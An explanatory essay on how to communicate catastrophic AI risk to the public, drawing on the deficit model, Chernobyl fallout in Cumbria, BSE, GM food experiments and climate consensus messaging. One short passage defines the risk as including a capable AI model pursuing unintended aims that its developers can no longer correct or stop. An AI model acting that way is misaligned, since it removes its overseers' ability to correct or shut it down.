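# How to discuss catastrophic AI risk with the public: lessons from GM foods, nuclear waste and climate change

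## What is the deficit model, and what was meant to replace it?

Risk communication is the practice of telling people about dangers and finding out what they think of them. Governments, companies and scientists have done this for decades with nuclear power, pesticides, vaccines, genetically modified (GM) food and climate change, and now do it with artificial intelligence, which some of its developers say could kill enormous numbers of people. For much of that time, many of them assumed that people distrust or oppose a technology because they know too little about it, and that information would change their minds. Social scientists call this assumption the deficit model.

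According to the deficit model, the public lacks knowledge, this lack causes distrust, and information from experts removes the distrust. The first claim is nearly always true, but the other two can still be false. Someone may know nothing about reactor physics and oppose a nuclear plant because its operator has lied before. A lecture on reactor physics will not change that person's mind. Brian Wynne, a Lancaster University sociologist and a leading critic of the model, takes public ignorance for granted in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), as a condition that scientists share. He disputes only its use as an explanation for distrust.

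Wynne traces the first explicit statements of the deficit model to the nuclear power disputes of the 1970s. Experts began to separate "real" risk, which they calculated, from "perceived" risk, which the public felt, and complained that people feared reactors more than driving. But the experts had calculated deaths from a plant's routine radioactive discharges, and had left out long-term waste, uranium mining, the spread of nuclear weapons and threats to civil liberties. Their figure did not cover those things, so worrying about them did not mean that people had misunderstood it.

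### The Bodmer report and the literacy surveys

The best-known official statement of this outlook is *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. It is usually called the Bodmer report after Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. Bodmer's group argued that wider understanding of science would make the country richer, improve public and private decisions and enrich people's lives. They wrote that hostility or indifference to science weakened industry. They attributed the demand for absolute safety in medicines and nuclear power stations largely to a mistaken belief that science could deliver it and to ignorance of comparative risks. Their most urgent message was that scientists should learn to communicate with the public and consider it a duty.

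The group was more careful than its later reputation suggests. Its members wrote that better understanding would not automatically produce consensus, and they told firms to be open about risks and not to treat the job as "selling industry". They also asked for research into whether better understanding changes how people decide, which implies they did not know. Nearly all their evidence that the public understood too little came from people who worked in or around science. John Ziman, a member of the group, recalled in *Public understanding of science* (1991) that they were surprised to find so little serious research on the subject.

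Surveys soon found large gaps in the public's knowledge of science. In one, more than a third of respondents believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and 46 per cent did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. Jane Gregory, writing for the website SciDev.Net, says such results led people to speak of a public "deficit" and seemed to support the Royal Society's remedy. By 1993 improving public understanding of science was government policy. But answers about DNA and the Sun are evidence only of what people know, and can't establish whom they trust or why. Later surveys that compared knowledge with attitudes found only a weak link between the two.

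### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

Wynne looked for a cause of distrust other than ignorance among hill farmers in Cumbria, in the north-west of England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on in-depth interviews with them about the fallout from the Chernobyl reactor accident.

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium out of the Chernobyl cloud onto upland Britain. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. But on 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, and scientists assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, the government extended it indefinitely over a smaller area. Within three months officials had cut the Cumbrian zone from about 500 farms to 150, which were still under restriction when Wynne wrote.

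The scientists based their prediction on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically so that plants cannot take it up. A lamb on such ground eats contaminated grass once and then recovers. But the Cumbrian fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so roots draw it back up into the grass and the lambs go on eating it. Scientists took about two years to work this out. Meanwhile, they advised farmers to hold on to their lambs, saying levels would soon fall. Farmers who took the advice ran up costs and then lost their compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period.

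The farmers did not know the soil chemistry either, but they understood hill farming, which the officials did not. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. Every hill farm is short of this grass, and one farmer said that it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Another official expected contamination levels to drop once the sheep were eating bought-in fodder such as straw, but the farmer who recalled this had never known a sheep to eat straw. The worst case was a field trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on plots at different concentrations and fenced sheep in on each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open fell would lose condition behind fences and spoil the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly dropped the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

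The farmers also had an older grievance. In 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, now the Sellafield nuclear complex, near the worst-affected farms, and the authorities hid the full extent of the accident for some thirty years. Many farmers suspected that the caesium had come from Sellafield. When interviewers asked why, farmers talked about the 1957 fire, and the interviewers took a while to realise that this was their reason. Government scientists countered that the ratio of two caesium isotopes is about ten to one in material from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl, and presented the difference as conclusive. They later conceded that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources that included weapons tests and the Windscale fire.

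Wynne concludes that people who cannot check a scientific claim judge the experts by what they can observe: whether their predictions come true, whether they admit mistakes and listen to others with relevant knowledge, who employs them, and how they behaved last time. The scientists lost credibility less because they were wrong than because they had spoken with such certainty and then failed to admit the error. A farmers' union representative said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" Few farmers voiced such doubts in public, since many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield. Officials who took their silence for acceptance could easily mistake the later anger for a sudden change of mind.

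This case covers one community, and the experts were wrong, so it cannot show how the farmers would have received accurate advice from an agency with a good record. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, a later account of the monitoring, reports that farmers widely accepted the surveys that established which flocks were clean enough for farms to return to normal, so measurements on their own animals evidently could persuade them. The case also does not make everyone an expert. Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists who re-examined it, warn against erasing the boundary between experts and the public, and want to keep expertise separate from political rights. On that view, the farmers deserved a hearing on the bentonite trial because they knew sheep, but a citizen without such knowledge may still have a right to a say in whether the country should have nuclear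 plants at all.

### The turn to dialogue

In the early 1990s British authorities insisted that BSE, or mad cow disease, posed no risk to humans, and in 1996 they had to withdraw that assurance. Wynne rejects the popular story that the public trusted scientists until then, and the Cumbrian case supports him. But BSE and the row over GM food in the late 1990s made public distrust impossible to ignore.

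In February 2000 the Science and Technology Committee of the UK House of Lords published a report called *Science and Society*. Lord Jenkin of Roding, who had chaired the inquiry, set out its main messages in a Lords debate a year later (2001). He said that people enjoyed popular science and valued technology, but that there was a "crisis of trust" in what scientists told them. When people seemed to reject science, they were often objecting to how officials had reduced a public question to a scientific one and so shut out their other concerns. The report therefore called for dialogue to replace the one-way "public understanding of science", and for regulators to work in the open. Wynne had been one of the committee's two specialist advisers, so its diagnosis does not independently confirm his.

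The government accepted almost all of the committee's 26 recommendations. In a survey report of the same year, the UK government declared the deficit model "less relevant today", and the Royal Society announced a gift of £1 million for dialogue with the public. But official language changed more easily than the assumption behind the model. Even in the debate that welcomed the committee's report, Lord Winston, chairman of the parent committee, said that people often object to science less once someone has explained the issues clearly, and that scientists needed to do much more explaining.

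Wynne's 2006 paper attacks this habit. He argues that institutions publicly abandoned the deficit model and then brought it back in new versions. They said the public lacked trust instead of facts, did not understand that science cannot offer certainty or that scientists are not responsible for how others use their work, or had not heard about the benefits. His strongest example is the government's ten-year science strategy of 2004. Ministers promised public debate early in a technology's development, and one reason they gave was that public scepticism might otherwise hold the technology back. They limited the debate to impacts, which left out who wanted the technology and for what purpose. A debate on those terms can help a technology gain acceptance, but it gives the public little chance to change the technology's direction.

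According to Wynne, people in open-ended interviews do not usually ask for a halt. They want institutions to admit that some effects will be unforeseen, to have a plan for surprises, and to answer for the purposes behind the work. These demands are more modest than the "zero risk" that officials attribute to them. However, Wynne relies on policy documents and selected fieldwork, and does not count how many dialogues served the old purpose. He also grants that most of the organisers were sincere. Some later exercises have had real influence on decisions, such as citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery to mirror the population. In 2026 the Royal Society returned to Bodmer's subject and judged that engagement had become much more two-way, though many of the problems of 1985 still felt relevant.

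### Five aims, and three targets of backlash

Much of the confusion over dialogue arises because the word is used for several different activities. An institution that tries to *inform* people succeeds if they learn what it wanted them to know, whatever they then decide. To *persuade* is to seek a particular belief or choice. To *warn* is to alert people to a danger so that they, or someone acting for them, can do something about it, so a warning fails if nobody acts on it, even if everyone remembers it. An institution *consults* when it asks for people's views but makes the decision itself, and it *shares a decision* when those views can bind it. In these terms, Wynne's complaint is that institutions said they were consulting people when they were trying to persuade them.

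"Backlash" needs the same treatment, because a hostile reaction can be aimed at the speaker, the technology or a policy. Cumbrian farmers stopped believing ministry scientists, while shoppers who refuse GM food are rejecting the technology. A person can also trust the geologists and accept nuclear power but still oppose a waste store in the next valley. Officials who confuse these targets will respond in the wrong way, usually by giving more facts about the technology to people who object to the speaker or the policy. Whether a reaction counts as backlash also depends on the aim, since a campaigner who wants a technology stopped will welcome hostility to it and a company that wants to sell it safely will not.

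### Catastrophic AI risk and the reversed message

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Someone could misuse an AI model, for instance to help build a biological weapon, or a very capable model could pursue aims that its developers had not intended and could no longer correct or stop. The term excludes job losses, biased decisions and faked videos, though these are serious matters. No such catastrophe has happened, so claims about it must rely on tests of present systems, analogy and argument, and informed people disagree widely about how likely it is.

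GM and nuclear firms reassured a worried public, whereas some of the companies that develop the most capable AI models warn the public about their own products. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

A seller's warning might seem more believable than a reassurance because it appears to go against the seller's interest, but listeners can find other motives for it. Talk of catastrophe makes a product sound powerful, and it may invite rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. A company that warns of catastrophe, unlike one that only reassures, also has to explain why it is building the product. AI companies reassure as well, often in the same statement, when they say that future systems could be disastrous and that today's are safe to use. The Cumbrian experience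 applies directly to these reassurances, since it showed that unqualified assurances are dangerous to the people who give them.

The deficit model can underlie warnings as well as reassurances. Someone who thinks the public would demand strict controls on AI if it understood the danger is making the same three claims, but about complacency instead of distrust. Complacency here means failing to act on a risk, and ignorance is only one possible cause. People may have heard the warning and not believed it, assumed that the government is dealing with the risk, or fully believed the warning but seen nothing they could do.

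## Does knowing more change what people think? Surveys and the case of climate change

The Cumbrian sheep farmers had an unusual history with the nearby nuclear site, so their case cannot show how often ignorance causes distrust elsewhere. Surveys can test the deficit model on whole populations. If the model is right, people who do badly on a science quiz should be clearly more hostile to science than people who do well.

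### A small link, and almost none for GM food

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) measured how closely knowledge of science went with favourable attitudes to it among people of the same age, sex and level of education. It used 193 national surveys from 40 countries, most of them from between 1989 and 2004. Because journals tend to print striking results and leave out dull ones, the team ran the same analysis on the raw data from every survey. Knowledge questions included whether lasers work by focusing sound waves and whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes. Attitude questions included whether modern science does more harm than good.

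The average link between knowledge and attitudes to science was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Squaring 0.08 gives 0.0064, so knowledge accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes. This percentage is approximate because 0.08 is a regression coefficient that already allows for age, sex and education. With a correlation of 0.08, 52 or 53 in every 100 people in the better-informed half of the population would be keener on science than the typical person, compared with 50 if knowledge and attitudes were unrelated.

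The link is small but probably not a fluke. Allum and colleagues, who call it "shallow but broad", added 200 imaginary results of zero to their data in case they had missed some surveys, and the average fell only to 0.05.

The average also hides differences between technologies. Adding up the coefficients in their statistical model gives these figures for each pairing of knowledge and attitude:

| Attitude towards | Link with general science knowledge | Link with knowledge of biology and genetics |
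|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | no data |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| GM food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The general-knowledge figures for nuclear power and genetic medicine do not differ reliably from the 0.14 for science in general, but the figure for GM food is reliably lower. People who know a lot of general science are hardly more favourable to GM food than people who know little. Knowledge of genetics is more relevant, but its link of 0.07 still accounts for only half of 1 per cent of the variance. The wording of the questions may help explain the slightly negative figure for environmental science. One asked whether modern science will solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life". A yes presumably counted as favourable, but a well-informed person could easily say no.

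An average near zero can also hide strong feelings on both sides. Allum and colleagues cite British research in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be either strongly for or strongly against it.

Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with a single survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. People who knew more had a more positive view of science in every country except Morocco. The link was 0.16 after adjustments, close to the 0.14 found in 2008. The measure of knowledge was crude, since it combined three questions that weren't designed as a quiz, including whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine. The team expects a better measure to show a stronger link.

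### Which way the link runs

Even this link may not mean that knowledge changes attitudes. People who like science read about it, so the attitude may come first. Or a third factor, such as having a parent who works in a laboratory, may produce both. Allum and colleagues avoid causal claims, and Sturgis and colleagues say that their data cannot settle the question.

Few information campaigns teach an average person enough science to reach the best-informed sixth of the population. Even if knowledge caused the whole link between knowledge and attitudes, learning that much would, on the 2008 figures, move the person's attitude to science in general only from the middle of the range to about the 56th percentile. Their attitude to GM food would barely change.

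Surveys also compare different people at one moment, whereas the deficit model predicts that the same person's views will change after learning something. To test that prediction, researchers have to give information to some people and withhold it from others, as they have done with GM food and climate change.

### Climate change and the well-informed sceptic

People who apply the deficit model to climate change blame ignorance for complacency, so they predict that concern will rise with scientific knowledge.

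*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this on a representative sample of 1,540 US adults. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10 and took a standard quiz on basic science. They also did fourteen maths problems because, in one version of the deficit model, people misjudge risks through hasty thinking as well as a lack of facts. In one problem, they had to work out the price of a ball, given that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

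Concern about climate change fell slightly as scores rose, the opposite of the prediction, with correlations of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for maths. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, a post from Kahan's research group, the less concerned got 12.6 of the 22 questions right on average and the more concerned got 12.3.

The overall figure combined two groups with opposite trends. Kahan and colleagues had also asked participants about their values. They call people who accept clear social ranks and dislike collective interference "hierarchical individualists", and people who want less inequality and more attention to common needs "egalitarian communitarians". The hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and the egalitarian communitarians at 7.4. As test scores rose, concern increased a little among the egalitarian communitarians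 (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The disagreement between the groups was therefore greatest among people with the highest scores, and the same was true for nuclear power.

The correlations account for 0.6 and 1.4 per cent of the variance, as little as in the Allum surveys. The gap of more than four points between the two groups is far larger, and worldview still predicted concern after the researchers allowed for test scores. This is good evidence that knowledge does not close such a gap. The study is much weaker evidence that knowledge polarises people, because the researchers questioned everyone only once and taught them nothing, yet people often cite it as proof.

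### How identity can shape the reading of evidence

Kahan and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated reasoning, in which people handle evidence in ways that favour a conclusion they already want. It starts when a factual question takes on a social meaning. If climate change is dangerous, governments will probably restrict industry. People who admire industry dislike that prospect, while people who blame industry for inequality readily accept it. Over time, people come to treat someone's opinion about the climate as a sign of whose side that person is on.

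People have a personal reason to share their friends' opinions on climate change. Kahan and colleagues imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who tells coworkers that climate change is frightening, and an English professor in Boston who tells hers that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Both risk losing the goodwill of people they depend on. But one person's vote or shopping is too small to affect the climate, so neither is worse off for being wrong about it.

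People look for evidence that supports their group's view and accept it readily, but they search for flaws in evidence against it. They can do this sincerely and without noticing. Someone who is good with numbers and knows some science will find more flaws and better counterarguments, which would explain why the best-informed people are furthest apart. Reasoning this way suits each individual but is bad for people collectively, because it makes a society slow to agree about a danger that threatens everyone.

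The paper calls this its authors' "best provisional understanding" and calls for experiments to test it. If this is correct, clearer information will not end the dispute as long as people feel that accepting it means betraying their own side. The paper suggests recruiting messengers from different communities and presenting policies in ways that appeal to different values, but the study did not test either approach.

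The explanation also implies that issues without a social meaning should not divide people in this way. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used 2006 and 2010 answers from the General Social Survey, a large and long-running US survey, to study six issues. The gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people with more education or scientific knowledge on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, but not on GM food or nanotechnology. The last two had caused controversy but had not become part of the wider political and religious conflict in the United States.

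The climate result is the weakest of these, because only 141 people had answered all the relevant questions. They also had to assume, for the survey, that climate change was happening, which many conservatives at the time disputed. The data are also too old to show where Americans stand on GM food today. But the contrast between issues is useful, because it suggests that education drives people apart only after an issue has become a sign of which group they belong to.

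Drummond and Fischhoff doubt that motivated reasoning fully explains this widening gap. Earlier research found the same gap among people who merely thought they knew a lot, and skill at arguing cannot explain that. Perhaps education raises people's confidence faster than their knowledge, so they take more extreme positions. Educated people may also be quicker to notice which side their party or church has taken. On all six issues, people who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept its findings.

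### The same evidence and reasonable disagreement

A more charitable interpretation is that nobody distorts the evidence. Two people who trust different sources can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same news. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how.

Suppose two people each think it 50 per cent likely that humans are warming the climate, and both then hear scientists report that this is so. The first thinks scientists would be 90 per cent likely to report it if it were true and 10 per cent likely if it were false, so this person's estimate rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent. The second also puts the chance of such a report at 90 per cent if the claim is true, but at 80 per cent if it is false, perhaps believing that funding or politics pushes scientists that way. This person's estimate rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about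 53 per cent. The two are now 37 points apart, though both applied Bayes' rule correctly. People who follow the subject closely also hear more from the sources they already trust, which can leave well-informed people on each side further apart than casual observers.

The second listener may be wrong to distrust the scientists, and may have picked up that distrust from friends, so the two explanations can overlap. Kahan's survey cannot distinguish between them, since both predict that the well-informed will disagree most. Their predictions differ more clearly when people see new evidence. Stronger versions of motivated reasoning predict that people will ignore unwelcome evidence or even move away from it, while the Bayesian account predicts that they will move towards it, and that those whose views were furthest from the evidence can shift the most.

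### Telling people that scientists agree

The most studied message about climate change is that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. Many people think far fewer agree. The message is based on the gateway belief model, which predicts that people who learn the true figure will raise their estimate of scientific agreement, then become surer that climate change is real and caused by humans, then worry more, and finally support action against it. This is a modest version of the deficit model, since it assumes that people are missing only one fact.

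Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested consensus messages on 10,527 people. A third read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Another third also read that 88 per cent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The rest, the control group, read a message that mentioned neither figure. Before reading the messages, participants estimated the agreement on human-caused climate change at 85 per cent on average, about 12 points too low.

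The team reported effects as fractions of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. The 97 per cent message had an effect of 0.47 on people's estimates of scientific agreement. Someone who had seen it would give a higher estimate than someone from the control group about 63 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The effect was only 0.10 on the belief that humans cause climate change, 0.06 on the belief that it is happening and 0.05 on worry. On support for public action it was 0.02, and the data fitted no effect slightly better than an effect.

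The largest of these effects is the least impressive, because participants were asked for the figure just after reading it. Some of the effect must be memory, though other experiments have detected it days or weeks later. The small changes in belief are more interesting, since nobody told participants what to think about the climate. The results match those of earlier experiments, which, when pooled, show an effect of 0.56 on estimates of agreement and around 0.1 on personal beliefs and worry. One review of such experiments found that messages of various kinds had no effect on support for action.

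This is awkward for the gateway belief model, though Većkalov and colleagues did not test the full chain. Some experiments, mostly in the United States, report that the message increases support for action indirectly, through its effects on beliefs and worry. But researchers randomly assign only the message, not the beliefs. The later links in the chain are therefore correlations, which raise the same doubts about cause as the Allum surveys. Worry about the climate may lead people to support a carbon tax, or their politics may explain both. A critic can accept that the message changes what people think scientists believe and still doubt that this change increases support for action.

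However, the results went against critics who expected the message to make things worse. As groups, people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, because they had started further from the truth. This is what the Bayesian account predicts. But among people who started from the same wrong estimate, those on the left tended to correct it more than those on the right. That difference could reflect either a reasonable discount for a distrusted source or a mild form of motivated reasoning.

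The samples limit how far the results generalise. The team recruited mainly through social media, two-thirds of participants had a degree, and nine were from Lebanon. Participants were already better informed than the public in many countries, so the message might have a larger effect elsewhere. Adding the 88 per cent figure did not help, perhaps because participants had guessed it almost correctly beforehand, or because it leaves a noticeable number of dissenters. This kind of message is harder to use for catastrophic AI risk, because AI experts disagree far more.

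Another, simpler reason why support for policy hardly moves is that facts about the climate do not settle who should pay. A person can accept that humans are warming the planet and still object to a fuel tax because it falls on people who have to drive to work. A sentence about scientific agreement does not address such questions, whereas citizens' assemblies on climate give their members days to argue about them.

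### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

Most people expect the deficit model to hold for AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report that between 64 and 74 per cent of people in each of four groups guessed that those who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 senior executives they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

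The researchers' own seven studies mostly found the reverse. In one, 234 US undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then said how much of their assignments they would let a chatbot write. Those with lower scores would let it write more. In a representative sample of 1,006 US adults, people who scored lower were more willing to have AI, rather than a human, invent a funny story or design a business plan. Across 27 countries, people viewed AI more favourably where there was less AI expertise.

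Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works. A program that tells a joke appears to have a sense of humour to someone who does not know it is matching patterns. In their surveys, people who scored lower on knowledge of AI found it more magical, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater enthusiasm. If the explanation is right, the effect should disappear for tasks that need no human qualities, such as calculation. In the last study, the effect reversed for such tasks, and people who knew more were keener to give them to AI.

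In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more afraid that it would turn against humans or make them obsolete. They also thought it less capable, yet were slightly keener on AI products. Their enthusiasm therefore did not come from a lack of fear, and willingness to use AI is a poor guide to whether someone thinks it is safe. People who knew more were less afraid, as the deficit model predicts, but the link is weak. The published statistics imply that knowledge accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in fear and 0.5 per cent of the variance in general enthusiasm for AI products. It accounts for about 10 per cent of the variance in the US adults' choices between AI and a human.

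Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the only one of the seven studies that asked people which AI tools they had used. Among its 401 participants, those who knew less about AI were clearly more likely to have tried image generators, website builders, scheduling tools or health apps. The link was weak for writing assistants such as ChatGPT, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis controlled for. So in this study people who knew less had tried more kinds of AI, but this does not show that they liked AI more. The reanalysis did not cover the other six studies, but those mostly measured what people said they would do.

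*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, found that people who are familiar with a particular use of AI tend to view it more positively, but that the evidence on AI literacy is mixed. Familiarity doesn't require knowledge, since someone can use a chatbot every day without any idea of how it works.

Warnings can also affect people differently depending on how much they know. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports a test of risk messages about chatbots that answer health questions. The messages lowered trust most among people who knew little about AI, bringing it closer to the level among better-informed people. But only people who knew more about AI became more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

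## Why did information fail to win trust in GM foods?

In March 1996, mad cow disease (BSE) forced the British government to withdraw its assurance that beef was safe. Later that year, the first cargoes of genetically modified soya and maize reached Europe from the United States. When ministers and companies said that GM food was safe too, shoppers could judge them by what had happened with beef.

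### What officials said about beef

BSE, a disease that destroys the brains of cattle, became an epidemic because cattle feed contained protein from dead animals. Officials thought it very unlikely to infect people, since they expected it to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. They took precautions anyway, such as keeping cattle brains out of food.

In 1990 a cat fell ill with a disease similar to BSE, and scientists began to take the danger to people much more seriously, but officials never told the public about this change. That year the agriculture minister, John Gummer, publicly fed a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter. According to the BBC's account of the later inquiry, whenever people worried about BSE they heard that there was no evidence it could pass to humans and that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced a new form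 of the fatal Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and said it probably came from infected beef.

A later government set up the BSE Inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. By the time it published its *Findings and Conclusions* (2000), more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were dying of the new disease. The inquiry concluded that the earlier government had not lied. It had believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry judged that government's "campaign of reassurance" a mistake.

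According to the BSE Inquiry, official statements that beef was safe often left out the condition that the industry had to follow the precautions. People therefore took "beef is safe" to mean that BSE could not infect humans at all. The Inquiry considered this impression a significant reason why people felt betrayed in 1996.

In trying to prevent panic, officials also failed to tell the people who carried out and enforced the precautions that BSE might endanger humans. Before 1996 many of them did not believe BSE was a danger to humans, so they applied the rules less strictly.

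Phillips and his colleagues thought that most of those responsible deserved credit for their handling of BSE. Many of the policymakers say they were extremely cautious and followed the science, but van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000* that the policy was not truly precautionary and did not take proper account of the evidence. The new Food Standards Agency promised to behave differently. Just Food quotes the agency's chairman, John Krebs, as saying, "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so."

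### The questions people asked

In 1998 Monsanto, an American company that sold GM seeds, ran newspaper advertisements in Britain promoting its crops. One argued that food biotechnology would feed future generations. That September, researchers began holding focus groups on GM food in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants strongly disliked the claim that GM crops could feed the world, and saw it as a manipulative marketing ploy. The focus groups showed how participants reacted to the argument, but did not measure the effect of Monsanto's campaign on public opinion.

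*Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports on all 55 groups in the PABE project, 11 in each of five countries. Most participants knew little about genetic modification, but few of their concerns rested on false beliefs about it. They asked why anyone needed GM food, who would benefit and who had decided to develop it. They also wanted to know why nobody had told them before it reached the shops, whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies, and who would be held responsible for any harm.

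Participants used facts, but not the ones scientists expected them to need. Some pointed out that bees fly from field to field, so pollen would travel. They knew from their own working lives that people do not always follow rules. Above all, they remembered how governments and companies had handled earlier risks. They distrusted institutions that denied being uncertain, though they did not demand certainty.

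BSE gave people a vivid example of what they already believed about institutions. Many officials and companies blamed it for ruining the reception of GM food, but Marris and colleagues list this explanation among ten myths about the public. People in the groups described BSE as typical of the way institutions behave, and had plenty of other examples. Their arguments were also much the same in all five countries, although the public controversy was far more intense in some than in others. If distrust came from this broader view of institutions, regulators could not restore trust just by promising that BSE would not happen again. Marris and colleagues thought regulators would have to admit past errors, explain how they had weighed the risks and benefits, punish mismanagement and keep this up for years.

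Focus groups show which arguments people use, but not how many people hold each view or what caused it. The PABE results also do not independently support Wynne's earlier work, since he helped lead the project. However, public attitudes to medicine support the same conclusion. *Biotechnology and the European public*, which reports a November 1999 survey, found that Europeans had turned further against GM food but still supported medical uses of the same technology. Ignorance of genetics alone cannot explain this difference, because both uses rely on the same genetics. The survey researchers thought that people would not accept the risks where they saw no real benefit or had moral objections. PABE participants saw more benefit in medicines, but they also thought that medicines were better tested and that patients received better information.

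### An experiment with beer and yoghurt

In an experiment published in 2003, Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer tested whether information would help to sell GM food. The experiment, described in Scholderer's *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe* (2004), had 1,650 participants from Denmark, Germany, Italy and the UK. Some read a glossy brochure with balanced information about gene technology in food. Others read product sheets about a GM beer that was better for the environment and a GM yoghurt that was better for health. Two more groups saw advertisements for these products, one appealing to people's taste for new things and the other to their social values. A control group saw the products but received no information.

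Participants then chose between a product labelled as GM and three conventional brands. If they had chosen at random, 25 per cent would have picked the GM product. In the control group, 20.3 per cent picked it, compared with 13.3 to 15 per cent in the four groups that had received information or advertising. Every kind of message reduced the GM product's share by about a quarter to a third, and the balanced brochure did no better than the product sheets.

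The messages made people's attitudes to GM food neither better nor worse. Scholderer and Frewer suggested that the messages reminded people of an attitude they already had, so that more of them acted on it. A shopper with vague doubts about gene technology might ignore them when looking at four yoghurts, but not after reading a page about the technology. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. People also saw the food without tasting it, and Scholderer thought that tasting a good product might persuade them where arguments had failed. Scholderer wanted to find out how to convince Europeans that GM food was acceptable, and was not hostile to the industry.

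Information may also have failed to win trust because favourable messages prompt people to think of objections. Scholderer describes an experiment by Peters in which 400 German consumers said what they were thinking as they read newspaper articles and watched television reports about gene technology. They raised more objections when the message was more favourable. On average, their attitudes did not change.

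*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) describes a related experiment in which 1,405 consumers in the same four countries received information about GM food. The information had little effect on their attitudes, and how trustworthy they found the source made hardly any difference. Their attitude to GM food seemed to determine whether they trusted the source. People who disliked GM food were suspicious of the motives of whoever was telling them about it. This makes it harder to argue that distrust of institutions turned people against GM food.

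If that is right, a trusted messenger would not have solved the industry's problem either. But the experiment measured responses to a message at one moment, whereas people in the PABE groups were talking about decades of experience. Past behaviour by companies and regulators could have created the dislike, which then made people suspicious of new messages. People may also have disliked GM food for some other reason and mentioned BSE when a researcher asked them to explain. The two studies do not show whether the distrust or the dislike came first.

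### GM Nation?

By 2001 the British government had been running field trials of GM crops for some years, and campaigners were tearing up the plants. A new advisory commission recommended a public debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed, and said it would also commission reviews of the science and economics. The debate, called GM Nation?, ran for six weeks in June and July 2003 under an independent steering board that included supporters and critics of GM farming.

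*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how the UK's GM Nation? debate worked. The organisers first held nine workshops to find out how people thought about GM crops, so that the public, rather than experts, would set the terms. Open meetings followed. About 1,000 people attended six large national events, local authorities and other bodies hosted about 40 more meetings, and voluntary groups held over 600. The organisers estimated that 20,000 people took part. Anyone could also fill in a 13-question feedback form, on paper or online, and 36,553 people did.

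The organisers knew that open meetings attract people who already have strong views, so they recruited 77 ordinary people from varied backgrounds to ten closed groups. These groups met twice, two weeks apart. In between, members read about GM crops, talked to friends and kept a diary.

The answers on the feedback forms were mostly hostile. Fruitnet reported that 86 per cent of respondents would not be happy to eat GM food, 84 per cent thought GM farming an unacceptable interference with nature and 93 per cent believed that profit, not the public interest, was driving it. Members of the closed groups were more open-minded but still very cautious. The steering board concluded that these members became more hostile as they learned more.

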